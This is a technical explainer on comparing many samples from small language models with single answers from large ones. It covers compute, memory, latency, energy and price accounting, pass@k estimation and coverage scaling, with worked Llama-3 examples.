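# Comparing large and small language models at equal compute: when many samples from a small model beat one from a large model

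## The question: one answer from a large model or many from a small one

A large language model is a program that answers questions by writing text one short piece at a time. Developers usually release these models in several sizes, and the larger ones are usually more accurate and more expensive to run. A model with 7 billion parameters can write about ten answers with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. If there is a way to pick a right answer out of the ten, the small model may solve more problems than the large one with the same computation. It does so on some tasks but not on others, depending on how hard the task is, how computing resources are measured, and how well the system can identify its right answers.

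The figure of ten comes from a 2024 paper by Hassid, Remez and colleagues. *The Larger the Better?* counts the arithmetic operations that Code Llama, Meta's family of programming models, needs for an input of 128 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version (7B) needs 1.69 trillion operations and the 70B version needs 17.60 trillion, which is 10.41 times as many. This compute ratio, r, is the number of samples from the small model that take as much compute as one from the large model. A sample, also called an attempt or a candidate, is one complete answer.

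### Why size sets the price of a token

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Nearly all the parameters sit in large matrices, and for every token the model multiplies those matrices by a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Each matrix entry takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of How To Scale Your Model, an online guide to running large models, derives this rule of thumb.

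By this rule, a 7B model uses about 14 billion FLOPs per token and a 70B model about 140 billion. For the Code Llama example, the rule gives 2 × 7 billion × 128 tokens, or 1.79 trillion FLOPs, about 6% above the measured figure. The rule ignores a part of the work that grows with the length of the text, and it applies only to models that use all their parameters for every token, which some newer designs do not. It also estimates compute per token, not per answer, so the small model can write ten answers with the compute of one large-model answer only if both models' answers are of similar length. If the small model needs twice as many tokens per answer, it can write five.

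### Why a second answer differs from the first

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate, simple procedure then picks one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary, in which "all" gets probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so repeating the question yields the same text every time. Random sampling instead picks each token according to its probability, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and "the" 33%. The model adds the chosen token to the text, computes new probabilities, and samples again. Two samples agree on this one word with probability 0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08², or about 0.33. They differ the other two times in three, and every later token depends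 on the earlier ones. In a mathematical solution, two samples might set up an equation in different ways, only one of which works.

A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. The procedure divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

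The best temperature depends on the number of tries. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that a 679-million-parameter model did best at 0.2 when it had one attempt per problem and at 0.8 when it had 100. Variety helps only when there are many attempts. Running the large model once, at the high temperature that suits the small model's many tries, is therefore likely to underestimate the large model's performance. Greedy decoding is usually the better baseline for a single answer, and Hassid and colleagues report it beside their sampled results.

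### Producing a right answer and recognising it

A system that draws many samples must produce at least one correct answer and then return a correct one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call these requirements coverage and precision in *Large Language Monkeys*. Coverage, which the programming literature calls pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. One-shot accuracy is coverage at k = 1, the share of problems a model solves with a single sample.

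How much ten tries help depends on the problem. Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that Codex, a 12B OpenAI model trained on public code, solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. If a sample succeeds with probability p, ten independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Ten tries therefore raise the chance of solving the middle problem from 17% to about 84%. The easy problem rises from 90% to nearly 100%, and the hard one reaches only about 5% and would need about 140 samples to reach 50%.

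Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval with one sample per problem, and for 70.2% of them at least one of 100 samples was correct. For Codex-S, a version trained further on standalone functions, the figures were 37.7% and 77.5%. Reaching 77.5% requires running the grading tests on all 100 programs and keeping one that passes. Chen and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no tests, which returns the program with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. With this rule Codex-S solved 44.5%, about 7 percentage points more than with one sample, compared with almost 40 more when the tests are used to choose the program.

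The selector is the rule that picks the final answer. The best kind is a checker, an automatic test of correctness outside the model, such as unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known outputs, or a proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof. With a sound checker, accuracy equals coverage. Proof checkers are close to sound, but unit tests can accept many wrong programs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, manually checked an early open model's programs for 12 problems with only two test cases each. All 12 programs had passed their tests, but 8 were wrong.

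Many tasks have no checker. The selector can then be a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer, or a reward model, a second model trained to score how likely each answer, or each step of it, is to be correct. Both can discard a right answer, and a reward model also uses compute to read every sample, which weakens the case for the small model. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested models on multiple-choice questions without a checker and found that a 70B model answering once can be more efficient than an 8B model with heavy sampling.

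### The 2021 experiment: 6 billion parameters against 175 billion

The best-known early case of samples standing in for size is an OpenAI experiment by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had written GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that enlarging the model raised the score very slowly. Extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. (The estimate did not last. By 2024 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8B model from Meta, was solving 84 of 128 GSM8K problems in at least three samples out of four, according to Brown and colleagues.)

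They instead trained a verifier, now called a reward model. They first trained a 6B model on the GSM8K training problems, sampled 100 solutions from it for each problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second 6B model to predict the label. At test time, the first model generated 100 solutions to a new problem, and the system returned the one the second model scored highest. This slightly outperformed a 175B model that was trained on the same problems and gave one answer at temperature zero. Cobbe and colleagues described the gain as roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

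The factor of thirty is about the ratio of the two model sizes, 175B to 6B, and not a saving in compute. If all answers are equally long, generating 100 samples from the 6B model takes 100 × 6 / 175, or about 3.4 times the arithmetic of one answer from the 175B model. The verifier also reads all 100 samples, which doubles the total to about 6.9 times. At equal arithmetic, the small system could have generated and scored only 14 samples. The experiment showed that a small model with a good selector can match a much larger one, but it did not compare them at equal compute.

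The 6B system improved with more samples up to about 400 solutions per problem, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing risk of drawing a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

### Against one large answer, or against as many as the budget buys

The 175B model in that comparison answered once. Much of the later literature also compares many samples from a small model with one from a large model, but at equal compute, such as ten answers from a 7B model against one from a 70B model. This comparison is fair at one budget, the smallest at which the large model can answer at all, and at that budget the large model cannot benefit from repeated sampling. With ten times the compute, the choice is between 100 samples from the small model and ten from the large one.

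The two comparisons can give opposite answers about the same pair of models. Suppose a benchmark has 70 ordinary problems, which a 7B model solves in 30% of samples and a 70B model in 70%, and 30 hard ones, which the 7B model never solves and the 70B model solves in 10%. These numbers are invented for illustration. With a perfect checker and r = 10, the expected scores out of 100 are:

| Budget, in 70B answers | Samples from 7B | Solved by 7B | Samples from 70B | Solved by 70B |
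|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 68.0 | 1 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 69.9 | 2 | 69.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 70.0 | 3 | 76.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 70.0 | 10 | 89.5 |

At the first budget, the small model solves 16 more problems than the large one. By then it has solved nearly all the problems it can, while the large model keeps solving hard problems as the budget grows. The crossover, where the large model becomes the better choice, falls at a budget of between two and three large-model answers. A paper that reported only the top row would be accurate but would mislead readers with larger budgets.

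Careful experiments therefore compare models across a range of compute budgets, letting each model draw as many samples as the budget allows. Hassid and colleagues did this for Code Llama. Brown and colleagues did it for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and found that the 8B model had higher coverage on two sets of mathematical word problems at every budget they tried, while the 70B model was almost always ahead on competitive programming.

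Comparing many samples from a small model with one answer from a large model still makes sense when the user's real alternative is a single answer from the large model. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) considered people who run models on their own machines, where memory is scarce. Eight attempts from a 7B model solved 27.5% of their hardest set of programming problems, against 27.1% for one attempt from a 32B model. The eight attempts take about 1.75 times the arithmetic if all answers are equally long, but they finished sooner because the hardware could run them in parallel. Larger models also gain from retries, and a 14B model with eight attempts solved 33.9%.

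### What the recurring benchmarks test

Seven sets of problems supply most of the evidence, four in programming and three in mathematics.

- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, gives the opening line and description of a Python function and asks for the rest, with an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each.
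- APPS has 10,000 problems from programming websites, at introductory, interview and competition level.
- LiveCodeBench collects contest problems with their dates, so that testers can keep only those that appeared after a model's training data ends.
- GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic.
- MATH has harder problems, from high-school mathematics competitions.
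- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest of 15 questions for strong high-school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Coverage means something different for programming and math benchmarks. A programmer who wants a new function can often write tests for it and use them to select a sample. A student with a new competition problem has no answer key, so coverage on GSM8K, MATH or AIME is an upper limit that an actual selection method may fall far short of. Even in programming, pass@k uses the same tests to choose the program and to grade it. Galanti and colleagues instead let the system choose a program with one set of tests and graded it on another, which better matches the situation of a user whose own tests are incomplete.

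## Pricing one sample: arithmetic, memory, time, energy and money

The figure of about ten 7B answers for one 70B answer is based only on arithmetic. Memory, time, energy and money each give a different ratio. Depending on the measure, one answer from a large model can be equivalent to anywhere from four to several hundred samples from a small one. The worked examples below use Llama-3 8B and 70B, which Meta released in 2024, because their designs are public and several of the main experiments use them.

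### Arithmetic

The rule of two FLOPs per parameter covers the fixed matrices that every token passes through. It leaves out attention, the operation in which a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) relates each new token to all the tokens before it. Brown and colleagues include it:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

Layers are the successive stages of the model, width is the number of values that represent a token inside it, and context length is the number of tokens before the new one. In every layer, the model compares the new token with a "key" for each earlier token, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per unit of width. It then adds up a "value" for each earlier token, weighted by those comparisons, which takes the same number of operations. The total is about 2 × layers × width multiplication-addition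 pairs per token of context.

The 8B model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The 70B model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, according to the file there for a retrained copy. Each token of context therefore adds the equivalent of 0.26 million parameters to the 8B model and 1.31 million to the 70B model.

With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds 3% to the 8B model's arithmetic and 2% to the 70B model's. At 8,000 tokens, close to the limit for both models, it adds 26% and 15%. The simple rule stays within 10% up to about 3,000 tokens for the 8B model and 5,300 for the 70B model, which is enough for most answers to school mathematics or short programming problems. The ratio r of the 70B model's arithmetic to the 8B model's is 8.75 by the simple rule but falls to 8.0 at 8,000 tokens, because attention takes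 only five times as much arithmetic in the 70B model.

The formula fits models with standard attention. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, uses a form of attention that stores less data per token but needs roughly four times the attention arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

A system that draws many samples for one question has to read the prompt only once. Brown and colleagues therefore count the prompt's tokens once and multiply only the answer's tokens by the number of samples. This can change a comparison a great deal. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers of 500 tokens, with the simple rule:

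- One 70B answer takes 140 billion × 1,500 tokens, or 210 trillion FLOPs.
- The 8B model reads the prompt for 16 trillion and writes each answer for 8 trillion. The remaining 194 trillion pay for 24 samples.
- If the 8B model read the prompt again for every sample, each would cost 24 trillion, and the budget would pay for only eight.

Sharing the prompt gives the small model about 15 extra samples in this case, whatever the budget, so the gain matters less as the budget grows. With the arithmetic needed for ten 70B answers that also share their prompt, the 8B model gets 103 samples instead of about 87. Comparisons against a single large-model answer therefore favour the small model most when prompts are long and answers short.

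### Memory

A running model has to keep two things in memory. One is its weights, another name for its parameters. At 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so the 8B model needs about 16 GB and the 70B model about 140 GB. The other is the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of every token read or written so far, so that the model does not have to recompute them at each step. Its size is:

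cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × values per head × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Heads are parallel parts of the attention operation. Both Llama models keep eight sets of keys and values per layer, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. The 8B model needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or 128 KiB, and the 70B model needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. An engineer's reference note, *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load* (2025), gives the same figure for the 8B model. *KV Cache Sizing*, from the storage-software company MinIO, gives the same 320 KiB for Llama-3.1-70B, a later model of the same shape, and warns that some references drop one of the two factors of 2, which halves the result.

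The total then follows the same rule as arithmetic. Galanti and colleagues count the shared prompt once and each answer separately:

memory = weights + cache bytes per token × (prompt tokens + samples × tokens per answer)

Suppose answers are 2,000 tokens long and the prompt is short enough to ignore. One answer from the 70B model takes 140 GB for weights and 0.66 GB for cache. In the same 140.66 GB, the 8B model's weights leave 124.66 GB free, and each of its samples takes 0.26 GB of cache, so about 475 samples fit at once. Equal arithmetic allows only about nine. Generating all 475 would take about 55 times the arithmetic of the single large-model answer, so equal memory allows the small model far more samples only if the hardware can do the extra work in an acceptable time.

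The number of samples that fit in memory falls quickly as answers get longer. For models of the same shape that can write 20,000 tokens, the limit is about 50 samples. Serving many users at once also lowers the limit. Galanti and colleagues calculate that 60 programming prompts with 50 samples each would need 46.9 GB of cache on a 7B model whose compressed weights take 5.57 GB.

The formula also leaves out the memory that the serving software uses. For a 7B model with eight samples, Galanti and colleagues calculated 15.4 GB and measured a peak of 21.6 GB. For a 32B model with one sample, they calculated 65.6 GB and measured 73.0 GB. The large model needs 4.3 times as much memory by the formula, but 3.4 times as much when measured.

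### Time

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose speed depends on how fast they do arithmetic and how fast they read from memory, known as bandwidth. A model generates text in steps, adding one token to each sample per step. A GPU can process several samples together as a batch. At each step, it reads all the weights from memory once, regardless of the batch size, and then does the arithmetic for each sample separately.

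Since the chip can read and calculate at the same time, Galanti and colleagues take the time of a step to be the larger of the two:

step time = max(bytes per weight × parameters / bandwidth, 2 × batch size × parameters / compute rate)

Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second and does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For each token the 8B model generates, reading its 16 GB of weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one sample takes 0.016 milliseconds. With a single sample, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Eight samples run together need 0.13 milliseconds of arithmetic per step, and the step still takes 4.8 milliseconds.

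The free capacity runs out when the two times are equal. The number of parameters appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the break-even batch:

B* = (bytes per weight × compute rate) / (2 × bandwidth)

For 16-bit weights, Galanti and colleagues get a threshold batch size B* of 153 for Nvidia's A100, 295 for the H100 and 290 for the B200. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, had already derived the same expression and added an analysis of cost. The chip time per token is the step time divided by the batch size, so it falls as the batch grows towards B* and then stays level. A batch larger than B* makes every user wait longer without reducing the chip time per token. *Inference Arithmetic* also gets 295, but with 8-bit weights. These halve the data read from memory, but chips also do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, so the threshold does not change.

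#### How many samples before the small model is slower

Now let N people use the chip at once. The large model draws one sample for each of them, and N is no greater than B*, so reading the weights sets its speed. The small model draws K samples for each, a batch of N × K. Once that batch exceeds B*, the ratio of the two step times is:

small model's time / large model's time = (small size / large size) × N × K / B*

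The small model stays at least as fast as long as this ratio is no more than 1. The most samples it can draw, which Galanti and colleagues call K_sys, is therefore:

K_sys = (large size / small size) × B* / N

This break-even count assumes that both models run on the same hardware at the same precision and write answers of equal length. On a B200, which has room for either Llama model, the 8B model gets the following allowance against one 70B answer:

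| People using the chip at once (N) | 8B samples before it is slower (K_sys) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,537 |
| 10 | 253 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 290 or more | 8 |

The last row is the ratio of model sizes, 8.75, rounded down. When the chip is full, arithmetic limits both models, so comparing them by time gives the same answer as comparing them by FLOPs. When the chip is less full, FLOPs overstate the time that extra samples take. The top row is not achievable because the 70B model's memory footprint has room for only 475 samples of 2,000 tokens.

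Extra samples are nearly free on a personal computer but not on a busy server. One person's request leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so extra samples can use the remainder. A provider uses it to serve other customers, whose requests it processes together in batches. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, head of the chip company MatX, said that a new step starts about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready, and that serving without batching could cost a thousand times more. When a batch is full, each extra sample takes a place that another customer would have paid for.

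#### Checking the model against measured times

Galanti and colleagues offer the formula as a guide to the pattern, not a prediction of exact times, but their measurements allow a rough check. They timed models on a B200 using MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, in a workload they describe as 60 prompts at once. The predicted column below is 60 × K / 290, with a minimum of 1. All times are multiples of the same model's time with one sample per prompt.

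| Samples per prompt (K) | Samples in all | Predicted | 3B measured | 7B measured | 32B measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 240 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 480 | 1.66 | 1.95 | 1.73 | 1.72 |
| 16 | 960 | 3.31 | 4.78 | 3.13 | 2.68 |
| 32 | 1,920 | 6.62 | 9.13 | 5.80 | 4.80 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 10.34 | 13.55 | 8.91 | 7.28 |

The formula predicts the 7B model's time well from eight samples upwards. It is too optimistic for smaller numbers, because even two or four samples add some time. It also predicts the same curve for every model size, but the 3B model's time rose almost twice as much as the 32B model's. Small models therefore lose their speed advantage after fewer samples than the ratio of sizes suggests.

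One likely contributor is the KV cache, which the formula omits. At every step the chip reads the weights once, but it also reads each sample's own cache. With 1,000 tokens of context, an 8B sample has 0.131 GB of cache, so 122 samples have as much cache as the model has weights. On an H100, reading that cache takes 39 microseconds per sample, more than twice the 17 microseconds of arithmetic. For the 70B model, the cache takes 98 microseconds and the arithmetic 144. In a very large batch, each extra sample adds the longer of its two times to the step, which is 39 microseconds for the small model and 144 for the large one, a ratio of 3.7 instead of 8.75. This is an estimate from chip specifications, but it points to a general difficulty for small models, whose cache does not shrink in proportion to their weights. The 70B model is 8.75 times larger than the 8B model but has only 2.5 times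 as much cache per token.

In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, memory bandwidth limits answer generation at every batch size. Providers use the idle arithmetic to read other customers' prompts, so it isn't available for extra samples. When they do this, a rack of 72 chips reaches its arithmetic limit at about 870 users, or at 130 when prompts are 25,000 tokens long. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic and 30% of their rated bandwidth. B* is the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, so these efficiencies would roughly double it. This is similar to Pope's rule of thumb that providers choose batches two or three times the theoretical break-even size.

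### Models that use only part of themselves

The formulas so far assume that every token uses every parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which much of each layer is split into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The amount of arithmetic per token then depends on the model's active parameters, the ones that token uses, while the memory needed depends on its total parameters.

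Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model with 276B total parameters and 12B active. The lab's larger model, Inkling, has 975B and 41B. At two FLOPs per active parameter, Inkling-Small needs 24 billion FLOPs per token and Inkling needs 82 billion. At 16-bit precision, their weights take 552 GB and 1,950 GB. Inkling therefore needs 3.4 times the arithmetic and 3.5 times the memory, but the two ratios are not always this close. Inkling-Small does about a sixth as much arithmetic per token as Llama-3-70B but takes four times the memory, so which of those two is the "small" model depends on whether you compare arithmetic or memory.

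Thinking Machines Lab estimates the arithmetic of an answer as 2 × active parameters × tokens written, and plots its results against both this figure and dollars. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Inkling-Small wrote 23,000 tokens per task and Inkling wrote 28,600, so Inkling used about 4.2 times as much arithmetic per task, compared with 3.4 times as much per token. The estimate leaves out attention and prompt processing, both of which can require a lot of arithmetic when a model works through long documents.

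The time per sample falls between what the model's active and total sizes would each imply. In a large batch, the samples together use nearly all the experts, so the chip reads the whole model at every step but does arithmetic only on the active part. Setting the reading time equal to the arithmetic time gives a break-even batch of B* × total / active. For Inkling-Small on a B200, that is 290 × 23, or about 6,700 samples. Pope's calculation, which counts experts instead of parameters, gives about 2,400 for a DeepSeek model that activates 32 of 256 experts.

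On an idle machine, a mixture-of-experts model can generate far fewer extra samples without taking longer than this seems to imply. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains why. DeepSeek V3 activates 37B parameters for one token, but a second sample usually activates different experts, so the amount of weight data the chip has to read grows almost in proportion to the batch until most experts are in use. In an ordinary model, the second sample reuses the weights already read for the first.

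For this reason, Epoch AI warns against judging the running cost of such models by active parameters alone, which makes them look cheaper than they are when providers aim for fast replies to short prompts. In that setting, Epoch estimates that a model that uses one expert in eight costs about as much to run as an ordinary model half its total size. By the same method, Mixtral 8x22B, with 140B total parameters and two of its eight experts active, costs about as much as an ordinary 90B model.

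### Energy

Since a chip draws power while it waits for memory, energy also depends on batching. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, isolated this effect. They had two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-1.5B, draw eight samples for each of 100 GSM8K problems and take a majority vote. The number of samples, the prompts and the voting rule stayed the same, and the total text written varied by no more than 1%. Only the grouping changed, from one batch of eight to eight separate runs of one. On A100 chips, relative to the single batch, the results were:

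| Grouping of the eight samples | Energy, Phi-3-mini | Energy, Qwen | Slow-case delay, Phi-3-mini | Slow-case delay, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of eight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two batches of four | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.97 |
| Four batches of two | 2.71 | 2.86 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| Eight runs of one | 4.64 | 4.86 | 5.77 | 6.12 |

The delay column gives the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of problems finished. Running Phi-3-mini one sample at a time lowered the chip's power draw from 178 watts to 140 but took almost six times as long, so it used far more energy. GPU time per 1,000 problems rose from 2.1 to 12.5 hours for Phi-3-mini and from 2.1 to 11.8 hours for Qwen.

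The result held on two more A100 machines per model. The energy penalty was smaller, at 2.6 times for Phi-3-mini and 3.3 times for Qwen, on multiple-choice science questions with answers of only a few tokens, run on older V100 chips. Kashaniyan and Jannesari measured only the GPU's energy, including idle use, and did not separate the possible causes of the penalty, such as rereading the prompt in each run. Their software also handled one problem at a time. On a busy server, the eight separate runs would share batches with other people's requests, so the penalty would probably be smaller.

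In a related test, generating eight samples in a single batch took 2.0 times the energy of generating one for Phi-3-mini on a V100 and 1.6 times for Qwen on an A100. Galanti and colleagues found a similar effect at larger scale, where 50 samples took 6.9 to 18.6 times the energy of one. Multiplying the energy of a single sample by the number of samples therefore gives an estimate several times too high for a system that batches them.

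Few studies give enough detail to check the resources they used. Kashaniyan and Jannesari looked at six earlier papers on drawing many samples, including one by Brown and colleagues. All six gave the number of samples, but none gave the number that ran at once or the energy used.

### Money

Companies that sell access to models usually charge per million tokens, both read and written. Erdil reports that in 2024 Fireworks, the fastest provider on ordinary Nvidia chips, charged 20 cents per million tokens for Llama-3 8B and 90 cents for the 70B model. The larger model cost 4.5 times as much per token but needed 8.75 times as much arithmetic. A customer could therefore buy four small-model samples for the price of one large-model answer, about half as many as equal FLOPs would allow.

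A price reflects the provider's hardware costs, profit margin, batch size and promised speed. Erdil estimates that providers charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. If margins on the two models differ by up to a factor of two, the true cost ratio might be anywhere from 2.25 to 9. Patel mentions coding assistants that charge six times as much to deliver the same tokens 2.5 times as fast.

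Token prices can also overstate the compute that repeated samples need, because a customer who sends the same question 24 times may pay for the prompt 24 times. With the 1,000-token prompt and 500-token answers above, equal spending at the 2024 prices buys four samples, while equal arithmetic on one's own chips allows 24 if the prompt is processed only once. Brown and colleagues add that chat services keep batches small to reply quickly, whereas a system that only needs the whole set of samples can run much larger batches. They conclude that running repeated sampling oneself can be cheaper than using a service built for chat.

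Still, price is often the only unit available, since companies do not publish the size of most commercial models. Brown and colleagues used it to compare models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from public software projects. An attempt cost $0.0072 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, $0.13 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $0.17 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With five attempts per problem, DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the problems at least once, for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude solved 26.7% for $51. All three models are now old, and the result reflects 2024 prices as much as the models' abilities, so a different price list could reverse it.

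### Which unit for which question

The right unit depends on what is scarce for the person asking. For the Llama-3 pair, with answers of 2,000 tokens and a short prompt, the choice matters more than most differences between sampling methods:

| Who is asking | Unit | 8B samples for one 70B answer | What to state with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher comparing model sizes, independent of hardware | FLOPs | about 9 | Answer lengths, and whether samples share the prompt |
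| Someone whose machine cannot hold the large model | Memory | about 475 | Precision and answer length |
| One person waiting for a reply on their own machine | Time | as many as memory allows, by the simple formula | Chip, batch size and number of users |
| A provider with full servers | Chip time | about 4 to 9 | Batch size and context length |
| Someone paying for electricity | Energy | depends on batching | Samples per batch, and whether idle power counts |
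| A customer of a paid service | Dollars | 4, at 2024 prices | Date, provider and how prompts are billed |

FLOPs are the best default for research, because anyone can recompute them from the model's published design and the number of tokens. They are a poor guide to waiting time on an idle machine, and for mixture-of-experts models they need to be reported with the memory figure. If researchers record the tokens read and written, the batch size and the hardware, readers can convert the result into whichever unit they need.

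## Measuring how success grows with the number of samples

A compute budget fixes how many samples each model can draw. To compare the models, a researcher also needs each one's coverage at that number of samples. The obvious estimates of coverage are biased or noisy, and these errors can favour one model size over the other.

### Estimating coverage without bias

The simplest way to measure coverage at five samples is to draw five answers per problem and check whether any is correct, but the result depends heavily on which five come up. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n, without replacement, include at least one correct answer:

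pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain only wrong answers. A benchmark's coverage is the average of one minus this fraction over its problems.

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is right twice. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. Treating 2/10 as the model's true success rate gives 1 − (1 − 2/10)⁵, or 0.672, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

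The shortcut would be right if the true rate were exactly 0.2, but a model with that rate will often get none, one, three or four right out of ten. Averaged over all possible scores, the shortcut gives 0.594, while the estimator gives the correct 0.672. The shortcut is too low because a score below the expected two lowers its result more than a score equally far above two raises it. The two formulas agree at k = 1, so using the shortcut to compare ten small-model samples with one large-model sample would, on average, underestimate only the small model's success rate.

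The number of samples n should be well above k. When n equals k, the estimator can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, which makes it very noisy. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives the estimator's variance when n = k as (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)²ⁿ, where p is the true success rate. For p = 0.2 and k = 5, the standard deviation for one problem is 0.47 with five samples, 0.29 with ten and about 0.08 with 100. *CodeGen* (2022) used 200 samples to evaluate open programming models for k up to 100.

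The best temperature depends on the number of samples, so a fair comparison tunes each model's temperature to the number it will draw. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models with up to 20 billion parameters. At some sample counts, the best possible mix of temperatures beat any single fixed temperature by about 10%, but choosing one temperature to suit each count closed much of that gap.

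### Coverage with up to 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues measured how far coverage can rise. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on 128 problems from GSM8K, 128 from MATH, 140 from CodeContests (competitive programming problems) and 130 from MiniF2F-MATH, where the model must write a proof that a proof checker accepts. They tested Llama-3 models on all four datasets, and also tested Google's Gemma models and the Pythia research models on MATH and CodeContests.

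Some very weak models solved far more problems when given more samples. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. However, none of the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

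The 57% probably overstates Pythia-160M's mathematical ability. The grading checked only final answers, and many MATH answers are short enough to guess in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote for GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but that model is much stronger than Pythia-160M.

They also fitted a formula to the curves:

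coverage ≈ exp(a × kᵇ)

Both a and b are negative. The one-shot accuracy is exp(a), the coverage with one sample. As k grows, kᵇ approaches zero and coverage rises towards 100%, faster when b is more negative. For example, a model with a one-shot accuracy of 10% and b = −0.2 would reach 23% with 10 samples, 40% with 100, 56% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds 13 to 17 percentage points, which explains why many measured curves look almost straight on a logarithmic axis.

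The formula fits most of the curves, but it fits poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. It also predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100%, which is wrong whenever a model can never solve some of the problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that coverage levels off at the share of problems with a non-zero chance of success. Errors in the benchmark can also keep coverage below 100%. The 70B Llama model failed one GSM8K problem 10,000 times because the answer key was wrong.

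### Similar curves, shifted sideways

Brown and colleagues noticed that models from the same family have coverage curves of similar shape on a given task. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of k and slid the curves sideways to meet at one point, the curves roughly overlapped. On a logarithmic axis, sliding a curve sideways multiplies every sample count by the same number. So if the small model needs five samples to match one from the large model, it needs about 50 to match ten and 500 to match 100.

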